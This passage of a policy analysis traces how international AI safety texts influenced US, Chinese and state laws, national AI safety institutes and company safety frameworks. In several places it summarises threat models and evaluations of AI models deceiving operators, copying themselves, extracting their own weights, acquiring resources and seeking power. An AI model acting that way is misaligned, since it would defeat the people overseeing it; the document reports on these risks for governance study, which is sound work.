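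Companies may also have influenced the form of the definition. In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could severely harm or kill many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Wiener's bills also measure harm in casualties or dollars, though their dollar thresholds are far lower. These are natural ways to measure a disaster, so the similarity only suggests influence.

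The Seoul summit plausibly contributed indirectly to SB 53's duties, and this is the strongest case for the influence of intergovernmental soft law. Companies promised at the summit to publish safety frameworks, which may have turned a practice of a few companies into an industry norm that California could then require. SB 53's findings call these frameworks "an industry best practice", but they credit the companies, and Anthropic had published its framework before Bletchley. Seoul's contribution to the duties is still better supported than a contribution from Bletchley to the law's definition of catastrophe.

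The working group's report influenced the substance of SB 53 less than its place in the findings suggests. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observes that, apart from legal liability, the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies in SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 an attempt to codify the recommendations, which is accurate but incomplete, because many of the ideas were in SB 1047 first. The report probably mattered most as political cover for Newsom to approve a narrower version of a policy he had rejected a year earlier.

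### New York's RAISE Act

The risk wording in New York's RAISE Act is even more clearly domestic in origin. Its definition of critical harm begins with the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The earlier version of SB 53 had nearly the same figures and the same unusual phrase, so one bill probably borrowed from the other, or the drafters shared a source.

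The bills differed more in what they required. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million. New York's bill also required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

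The evidence that intergovernmental texts contributed to New York's definition is very weak. New York's legislators could have taken everything distinctive in their definition from California or from the advocates and experts who worked on both bills. If international texts influenced them at all, they most likely did so through the same scientific and company documents that Californians used.

### The 2023 executive order

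Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 issued the Hiroshima Code and two days before the Bletchley summit opened. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president require information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their plans, their protections for the model's weights and their safety test results to the government. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

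The summit came too late to have caused the order. The Biden administration had announced in July that it was preparing one, and an order of that length takes months to clear with the agencies it instructs. The Hiroshima negotiations did overlap with the drafting, but the United States had itself supplied much of the G7's list of risks. The order also explicitly directed officials to promote American policy abroad by encouraging allies to support commitments like those American companies had made. The summit may have given the White House a deadline, since it would have been awkward for the vice-president to arrive at Bletchley with nothing to announce, but that would perhaps have affected only the order's date.

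The order does not explain its computing threshold, and the G7 and Bletchley texts contain no similar threshold. The July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 operations is a plausible source.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports but had not finalized it. The United States remained a party to the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima process, but neither stopped him from ending the main federal reporting requirement for the kind of model they describe.

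Trump's revocation of the order is good evidence that a warning of catastrophe, by itself, does little to restrain a new government, but it is weaker evidence about international commitments in general. At Bletchley, governments agreed only to act on the risks of frontier AI "as appropriate", so Trump could revoke the order without breaking a promise. A firm commitment to keep a reporting requirement would have been a better test, though he might have broken it.

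The order's wording lasted longer in state law. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers that pass a threshold, which the law states in the same words Biden's officials wrote for the order. Only the legislature, the voters, Congress or a court could remove it.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China is a useful comparison because it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD but agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The Framework is guidance for government, industry and researchers and imposes no legal duties. It warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

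This wording is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It resembles the clause on power-seeking that negotiators cut from the British draft, so the final Declaration cannot have been its source. Chinese diplomats had probably seen the draft, but a simpler explanation is that the idea was familiar from technical research on AI safety.

The Framework names China's own Global AI Governance Initiative as its source. President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. It is a statement of Chinese policy addressed to other countries, and no other government negotiated its text. The Initiative calls for AI to remain under human control. The earliest dated Chinese version of this demand is in the domestic ethical norms for AI that a government expert committee issued in September 2021, two years before the Declaration.

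TC260 published version 2.0 of the Framework in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The committee said it revised the Framework because the technology and its risks had changed. By then Chinese researchers had published experiments on models that copy themselves, and Chinese experts had contributed to the International AI Safety Report. The summits may have helped by bringing these experts into regular contact with foreign colleagues, but there is no textual evidence of this.

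The evidence that intergovernmental texts contributed to the Framework is weak, though stronger than in New York's case. Chinese officials publish little about how they draft such documents, so the omission of Bletchley from their named sources tells us less than it would in California. They also have a political reason to present their policy as Chinese in origin. Even so, the Framework shows that a government can describe loss of control more starkly at home than in a declaration it negotiates with 27 others.

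## Did international texts shape the mandates of AI safety institutes?

A government can set up an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, without passing a law. The institute needs a budget, technical staff and companies willing to share their models. A nonbinding text should therefore lead to an institute more easily than to a statute, and the timing seems consistent with that. The first government announcement of an AI safety institute came a week before the Bletchley summit, and by the end of 2024 an international network of institutes and similar offices had ten members.

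The summits probably helped persuade several governments to create an institute, but there is much less evidence that any text determined which risks governments asked the institutes to study.

| Body | Announced | Basis of its mandate | Connection to international texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | 26 October 2023 | Policy paper of 2 November 2023 | Cites agreements at the Bletchley summit, but not the Declaration by name |
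| US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 | Executive order of 30 October 2023 | Announcement came during the summit and mentions the G7 code in passing |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | December 2023 | Government decision | Came seven weeks after Bletchley |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission decision, then the AI Act | European Parliament had proposed an AI Office in June 2023 |
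| Canadian AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | Federal budget | Came between the Bletchley and Seoul summits |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Government plan, later the AI Basic Act | President announced it at the Seoul summit |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | National AI programme | India agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but is not in the network |

### Britain had a testing body before the Declaration

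The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. In April 2023, the UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented it mainly as a way to build British capability in large AI models and spread their use in public services. Safety was part of the plan, chiefly because businesses and the public would be slow to adopt models they did not trust. The press release does not mention loss of control.

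The emphasis changed over the summer. In June, ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the coming summit as a key focus, and reported that AI companies had agreed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. The Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) described its mission as building a team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Its partners included ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. A ministerial statement later that month, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), explains that the new name was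 meant to acknowledge this work on frontier risk.

Britain therefore had a public body testing for dangerous capabilities about eight weeks before any government agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Preparations for the summit may have hastened the change, since the Taskforce needed results to present there. But that would be an effect of hosting the summit rather than of the Declaration's wording, which did not yet exist.

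The change also had domestic causes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates British concern about catastrophic risks from AI to around 2012, when companies such as London-based DeepMind were making impressive progress. For most of the next decade the government paid more attention to bias and other immediate problems, but its 2021 AI strategy ended by proposing future work on catastrophic risks. ChatGPT's release then made the subject urgent.

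### The host's wording became the summit's wording

In September 2023, the British government published a short paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on what the summit would cover. In a clear case of uploading, the version updated the day before the summit opened defines frontier AI in the same words the Declaration would later use, as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced of the day.

The paper also names the two risks the summit would focus on, misuse and loss of control. It associates loss of control with advanced systems that people would want "aligned with our values and intentions". The Declaration's clause about alignment with human intent resembles this wording, so it more likely came from Britain than from the other delegations, though the idea was common among AI researchers. The paper says discrimination and misinformation were better left to existing international processes.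 *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also credits the British government with setting the summit's scope.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that "humanity could lose control of AI completely" in the most unlikely but extreme cases, and quoted the experts' 2023 statement on extinction risk. He said "we will establish" the institute, which did not depend on other governments' agreement, but could promise only to "push hard" for an international statement on the risks.

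The British government had already paid for a testing body and announced its permanent successor, the institute, before it signed the Declaration, which supports safety testing. Crediting the Declaration with the institute would therefore be a close example of the selection effect, in which a text appears to have caused a policy that its signatory had already chosen.

The Taskforce probably influenced the summit more than the Declaration influenced the Taskforce. In its second progress report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) planned ten-minute demonstrations on the summit's first day about misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In a statement published by the UK Parliament after the summit, a minister said that these demonstrations and a British discussion paper had informed the attendees, who recognised misuse, loss of control and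 leaps in capability as particularly pressing. The demonstrations came too late to change the Declaration, but they may have influenced what officials concluded from the summit.

### The British mandate was more specific than the Declaration

The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came out on the summit's second day. It lists four areas for early evaluations:

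- capabilities that help people cause harm, such as assistance with cybercrime, chemistry or biology
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the security of AI systems and the strength of their safeguards
- loss of control

The Declaration also mentions weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation in some form, but it treats control very differently from the founding paper. It refers to "unintended issues of control" without specifying them. The founding paper lists abilities that a tester could look for: deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. It adds that the institute might track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones. That idea may have come from the Hiroshima Code, published three days before the paper, which mentions models that train other models, but the Taskforce's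 own researchers are at least as plausible a source.

Negotiators had weakened the Declaration by cutting a British warning that AI systems might seek influence and reduce human control. The institute's founding paper still describes that kind of danger in some detail, and reports some experts' concern that losing control of advanced systems could have "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". The weaker Declaration therefore did not lead Britain to give its institute a milder mandate. A stronger one would probably have made little difference either, since loss of control was already one of the four areas.

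The summit did affect some of the institute's tasks. The paper cites agreement there that AI developers and deployers share responsibility for safety, and that governments should share evaluation results where they safely can. The institute also took on the secretariat for the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Sunak had proposed the report himself, but it needed other governments to nominate advisers, so the international agreement gave the institute work it would not otherwise have had.

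The mandate came with money and staff, but much weaker legal powers. Ministers promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher. By the time of the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), less than a year later, the institute had hired more than 30 technical staff. It was "not a regulator", relied on companies to share models voluntarily and had no say over their release.

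### The American institute borrowed a name and a date

The United States announced its AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at Bletchley. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help the department carry out its duties under the executive order President Biden had signed two days earlier. It would help develop testing standards and ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places to test models. NIST (2023), which housed the institute, also called it part of the response to the order. The Commerce release mentions the G7 code only when describing Raimondo's diplomatic work.

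The executive order assigned tasks to the Commerce Department without creating an AI safety institute. When the Americans announced their institute, they used the name Sunak had announced six days earlier, and the release promised cooperation with the British institute. The summit probably affected the timing of the announcement and the institute's name. The institute's work came from the order, which would have required most of it under any name. Congress also provided less money than the British Treasury, setting aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024.

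### Later governments copied an organisation more than a warning

Influence is more plausible for the governments that set up institutes later. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, lists Japan and Singapore among the countries that established institutes between the first two summits, along with the EU's AI Office and its AI safety unit. The shared name and close timing are consistent with emulation.

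Of these cases, the EU is the weakest for influence, because the European Parliament had proposed an AI Office before the Bletchley summit and the AI Act gave the office regulatory duties. Japan is a stronger case. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced an institute with the same name as Britain's within two months of the summit, and it opened in February 2024. But its guide to evaluating AI safety, published that September, was based mainly on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The guide's headings include toxic output, fairness, privacy and robustness, but not loss of control. Japan appears to have adopted the British form of organisation but drawn the content of the institute's work largely from domestic policy.

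Canada announced C$50 million for its institute in April 2024, six weeks before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul texts cannot have been the cause. Bletchley, the British and American examples, and Canada's prominent AI researchers remain possible causes. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol announced an institute while hosting the summit in May, much as Sunak had in Britain. Summit hosts want something to announce, and a planned institute is convenient. The AI Basic Act later gave the Korean institute a legal basis.

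India's AI safety institute, announced in January 2025, shared its name with the earlier institutes but had a very different mandate. The government planned it as a network of existing universities and research bodies, with an emphasis on Indian data, languages and social conditions. India had agreed to the Bletchley warning about frontier AI, but the plan did not centre on that warning.

These governments more likely modelled their institutes on the British one than on any sentence in the Declaration. The closest the Declaration comes to recommending an institute is encouraging governments to develop "relevant public sector capability". That phrase is quoted much less than the word "catastrophic", but it is closer to what governments went on to build.

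### Seoul asked institutes to work together

The Seoul texts of May 2024 dealt with AI safety institutes directly. In the leaders' main text, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), governments support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand these institutes and similar bodies. This wording endorses what some governments were already doing and does not oblige others to start.

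Ten countries and the EU supported an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They commended the work to create institutes and announced a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They also described possible next steps, such as exchanging evaluations, monitoring incidents and sharing information about models. The statement's strongest words about danger are "harms" and "risks", and it does not mention catastrophe, weapons or loss of control.

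The network's members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, within six months of the Seoul Statement. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explicitly builds on that text, and members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. This is good evidence that the text had an effect, because governments announced a specific new body, named the text behind it and then created it. The British and American institutes would probably have cooperated anyway, but a network of ten members needed some collective decision.

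The network had little influence on which risks its members studied. Members agreed to set common priorities "in line with our mandates", so each government continued to decide what its own institute was for.

The network's membership also suggests some limits to the Seoul Statement's influence on the creation of institutes. Germany and Italy supported the statement but did not join the network with institutes of their own, perhaps because the European Commission was a member. Kenya joined without having supported the statement. Australia supported the statement and joined the network but did not announce a dedicated institute until November 2025. However, Canada and South Korea both opened their institutes in the month of the San Francisco meeting. Both had already announced their plans, so the meeting may have served as a deadline.

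### Did softer summit wording lead to the new names?

The summits began to place less emphasis on safety before the institutes changed their names. In October 2024, Csernatoni (2024) observed in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that France had played down safety in favour of economic growth in its plans for the Paris summit. The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain renamed its institute on 14 February, the United States did so in June, and the international network announced a new name in December. The New Delhi summit took place in February 2026, too late to have influenced any of these changes.

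Given this sequence, the Paris wording could have influenced all three, but the circumstances make that unlikely. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because officials thought it did not adequately address national security. Three days later, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The British change was therefore partly a move away from the Paris agenda.

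The British institute continued to work on loss of control under its new name. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and extracting its own weights. That July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Both projects closely match the 2023 founding paper. The societal risks in that paper, especially bias, lost more priority than loss of control did.

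The American change was larger. In January 2025, before the Paris summit, President Trump had revoked the order behind the institute, and his government did not sign the Paris statement either. On 3 June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also compare American and rival AI systems, look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign ones and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick's statement does not mention loss of control.

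Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties and from industry. The centre did stay at NIST and continue to evaluate dangerous capabilities, which supports MacKenzie's view, but Carvao seems closer to the truth about the mandate. The word "demonstrable" tends to favour risks that testers can already show over those that might come with more capable models, and in 2025 loss of control still seemed to many officials to belong to the second group.

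The United States had agreed to the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but neither prevented this change. The institute outlasted its founding order, which suggests that domestic supporters found it useful. In June 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST by law.

Incidents seem to have done more than summit texts to revive American interest in testing. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later the government had still not released the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

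By November 2026 the American body had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, explains that the federal government had generally replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Sunak had used the same term for AI that humanity might lose control of, but the new label did not add that risk to the centre's remit. How the centre operated is better evidence of its ability to warn the public than either of its new names. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

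The network changed its name after its two most prominent members had dropped "safety" from theirs. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced on 9 December 2025 that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes kept "safety" in their names, so membership did not require dropping the word. The network most likely adopted a name the Americans could accept, although its members attributed the change to their evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

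The network's work since then has been technical. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, since a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. It is for independent evaluators, who could apply it to hacking or self-replication as easily as to ordinary office tasks. The members plan to work on AI agents next, where testing for loss of control is hard to avoid, even if the network uses another name for it.

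## Did these texts change what AI companies promised and did?

AI safety institutes mostly test the models that companies choose to show them, so their usefulness depends on whether companies cooperate. Company promises are also easier to study than laws, because a safety policy is usually public and dated, and outsiders notice when a company rewrites it. The main promises with an international origin are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. These commitments probably led several large companies to publish safety policies earlier than they otherwise would have. There is much less evidence that they changed how companies build or release models.

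### What the companies promised in Seoul

The companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

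This is much firmer than the governments' promise at Bletchley to act "as appropriate", but the risk wording is vaguer than Bletchley's. The text does not contain the word "catastrophic" or mention loss of control or weapons, so each company could decide which risks were severe and what level of risk was intolerable. The thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements", but none of the OECD, G7 or summit texts contained a threshold.

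Companies could also revise their promises. The text allows their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as the science changes, provided they explain the revisions publicly. The promise to halt is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company could drop even that promise if it gave its reasons publicly.

Part of the Seoul text came from the commitments that companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Its introduction lists current best practices, from red-teaming to the use of AI on "the world's greatest challenges", and these cover the same eight subjects in the same order as the White House commitments. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government acknowledges that the text built on those commitments and on the Hiroshima Code.

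### Three companies had already done it

The new elements in Seoul, the thresholds and the published framework, came from the companies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, after working on it with METR, the nonprofit formerly known as ARC Evals. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the summit. All three have what researchers call an if-then structure: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names these three as the only signatories with detailed policies before Seoul.

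This is another case of uploading, but here companies supplied the policy instead of a government. An OpenAI executive quoted in the UK government's announcement welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Crediting Seoul with the first three frameworks would therefore be a clear case of the selection effect. Google DeepMind may have timed its publication for the summit, but it could hardly have written the framework in response to a text that companies had not yet signed.

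### Nine more frameworks in ten months

The other signatories are a better test. Four more companies joined the original 16. By March 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks, nine more than at the time of the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

Three of those four gave Seoul as a reason. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the company's framework as "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) goes further and says the framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments. Amazon described its framework as consistent with its endorsement of the commitments. These are the strongest citations of any text discussed here, because each company cited a specific promise in the document it had promised to write. A company might still prefer to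 credit a summit when the real reason was advice from its lawyers or pressure from competitors, but the dates support what the companies wrote.

Meta's case is especially persuasive because the company had campaigned for releasing powerful models openly, yet its framework accepted that some might be too dangerous to release. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, points out that Meta did not publish its framework "entirely at their discretion", since it had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds.

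The table shows which of the three central elements of the Seoul promise each company had put in writing, according to the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison.

| Company | Framework before Seoul | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | yes |
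| Meta | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | no | yes | yes | yes |
| G42 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | no | yes | yes | no |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | no |
| Magic | no | yes | no | yes |
| Naver | no | no | yes | no |
| Nvidia | no | no | no | yes |
| Cohere | no | no | no | no |

Six of the 20 signatories had all three elements, and three of those six had frameworks before the summit. By this measure, Seoul can have added at most three complete frameworks (Meta, Microsoft and G42) and five partial ones. Cohere's framework is not counted because it has none of the three elements. Amazon's meets most of the promise but omits the hardest part, a commitment to stop developing a model that crosses a threshold. Amazon does undertake not to deploy such a model until it has suitable safeguards.

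The companies also chose different dangers to address. Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, while Naver, a South Korean company, named loss of control as one of its two main risks. Cohere concentrated on present-day problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. One would expect this variety from a text that called for a framework on severe risks without naming any.

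A company can also publish a weak framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the frameworks when they came due. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group found every company's risk thresholds vague and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

### The companies that did not publish

Eight of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments failed to publish a framework for severe risks, a figure that researchers often cite. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published any safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either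 document as a framework for severe risks.

The same six companies were on METR's list in March 2025 and in December. A company that missed the deadline by a few weeks might have been slow, but one that still hadn't published after ten months had probably decided it wasn't worth the effort. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, presented in June 2026, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues repeated the count of eight and noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published.

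The Seoul text may nevertheless have had some influence in China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the commitments used language similar to the Seoul text's on red-teaming, transparency about models and internal safety organisation. Most of the companies had not been in Seoul, so the language appears to have spread from the Seoul text, although both texts describe practices that were already common in the industry. The commitments also had modest effects. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 13 Chinese developers, only three of which had published the results of risk evaluations.

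Signing does not predict a good safety record either. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a ranking of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek had signed only the Chinese commitments. Mistral had signed in Seoul and missed the deadline. xAI had signed and published a framework, then fell from fourth place to seventh. The index covers much more than the Seoul promises, so it does not measure compliance with them, but xAI's grade is a reason not to treat a published framework as proof of safe conduct.

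The best evidence of what companies did comes from cases where they applied their own frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and protections against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the thresholds in its framework. This if-then promise worked as intended, but Anthropic had made it before the Seoul summit. Amazon, a later adopter, published tests of its Nova Premier model in July 2025 for the three dangerous capabilities in its framework, and judged the model safe to release. The summit may well have led to those tests, but the results did not change the decision to release the model. No signatory seems to have cancelled a model because of the Seoul promise.

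### The White House commitments

The most careful study of whether companies keep such promises is about an American text. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the wording described, and 0 otherwise.

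Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only material that companies had released by the end of 2024, so a low score can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publicly showing it.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

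Scores varied even more between commitments:

- Labelling AI-generated sound and images scored 92 percent, partly because companies that did not make such models received full marks. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 percent.
- Rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored 34 percent, and half the companies scored zero.
- Protecting model weights scored lowest, with 11 companies at zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another, and the lower figure fits the company scores they report.

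Companies seem most willing to do what already suits them. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology. The results on weight security are harder to interpret, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help attackers.

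The study can't show that the commitments caused any of this. It has no scores from before July 2023, and the researchers counted actions from the start of that year, so a company could earn credit for something it did six months before signing. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which is the selection effect. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, so that readers can see whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

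### Reporting on the Hiroshima Code

In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code. Organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the Code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions cover how organisations identify and manage risks, what they disclose, how they govern themselves, how they label AI-generated content, and what they spend on safety research and on wider social benefits.

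Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Japan had led the Hiroshima process, so the strong Japanese turnout suggests that a government's attachment to a text can affect whether its companies respond. Meta and xAI did not take part, although both had signed in Seoul.

The answers are useful as descriptions, letting a reader compare, for example, how a cloud company and a telephone company define an unreasonable risk. But they are poor evidence of change, because the questionnaire asks what an organisation does now, and organisations write their own answers. Microsoft writes in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it is "fulfilling our voluntary commitments to submit this Report", and notes "significant overlap" between what different frameworks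 expect. A company that tests its models once can describe the same tests to the G7, the Seoul governments and the European Commission, and each could claim credit for them.

Nobody seems to have documented a company changing a safety practice because of the Code or its questionnaire. Some companies may have made such changes, since an employee answering a question about incident reporting may discover that the company has no procedure for it. The OECD could find out by asking organisations what they changed since their last report and why. The framework's clear effect so far is the reports themselves, which would not exist in this form without it.

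### How well the promises lasted

Companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly since Seoul, sometimes to make them stricter and sometimes to give themselves more freedom. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The following month, Anthropic revised its policy in ways that outside observers thought weakened it, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Anyone could object to the revision, and some people did, but nobody could require Anthropic to answer. Rost overstates this in saying that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences, and on that basis rates voluntary company commitments as failing on accountability.

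The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. On this argument, a developer that stops while its competitors continue falls behind without making the world much safer. The argument is serious, but it applied equally well in 2023, when Anthropic first made the commitment, and in 2024, when the company promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

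Whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. The change seems to contradict the promise not to develop such a model, but the commitments allow companies to revise their approaches if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. The commitments also partly addressed the problem Anthropic cited, because 20 companies had agreed to stop under similar conditions. But each company set its own thresholds, several never published any, and a company that carried on would face no consequences, so Anthropic had little reason to expect the others to stop.

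The international text seems to have played almost no part in the dispute. Anthropic's stated reason concerned competition. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, called the decision "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried that without clear thresholds danger might increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Neither argument relied on the Seoul promise. If a promise made to two governments had much force of its own, critics would probably have quoted it against a company that had just abandoned something so similar, and the company would probably have explained why it did not apply.

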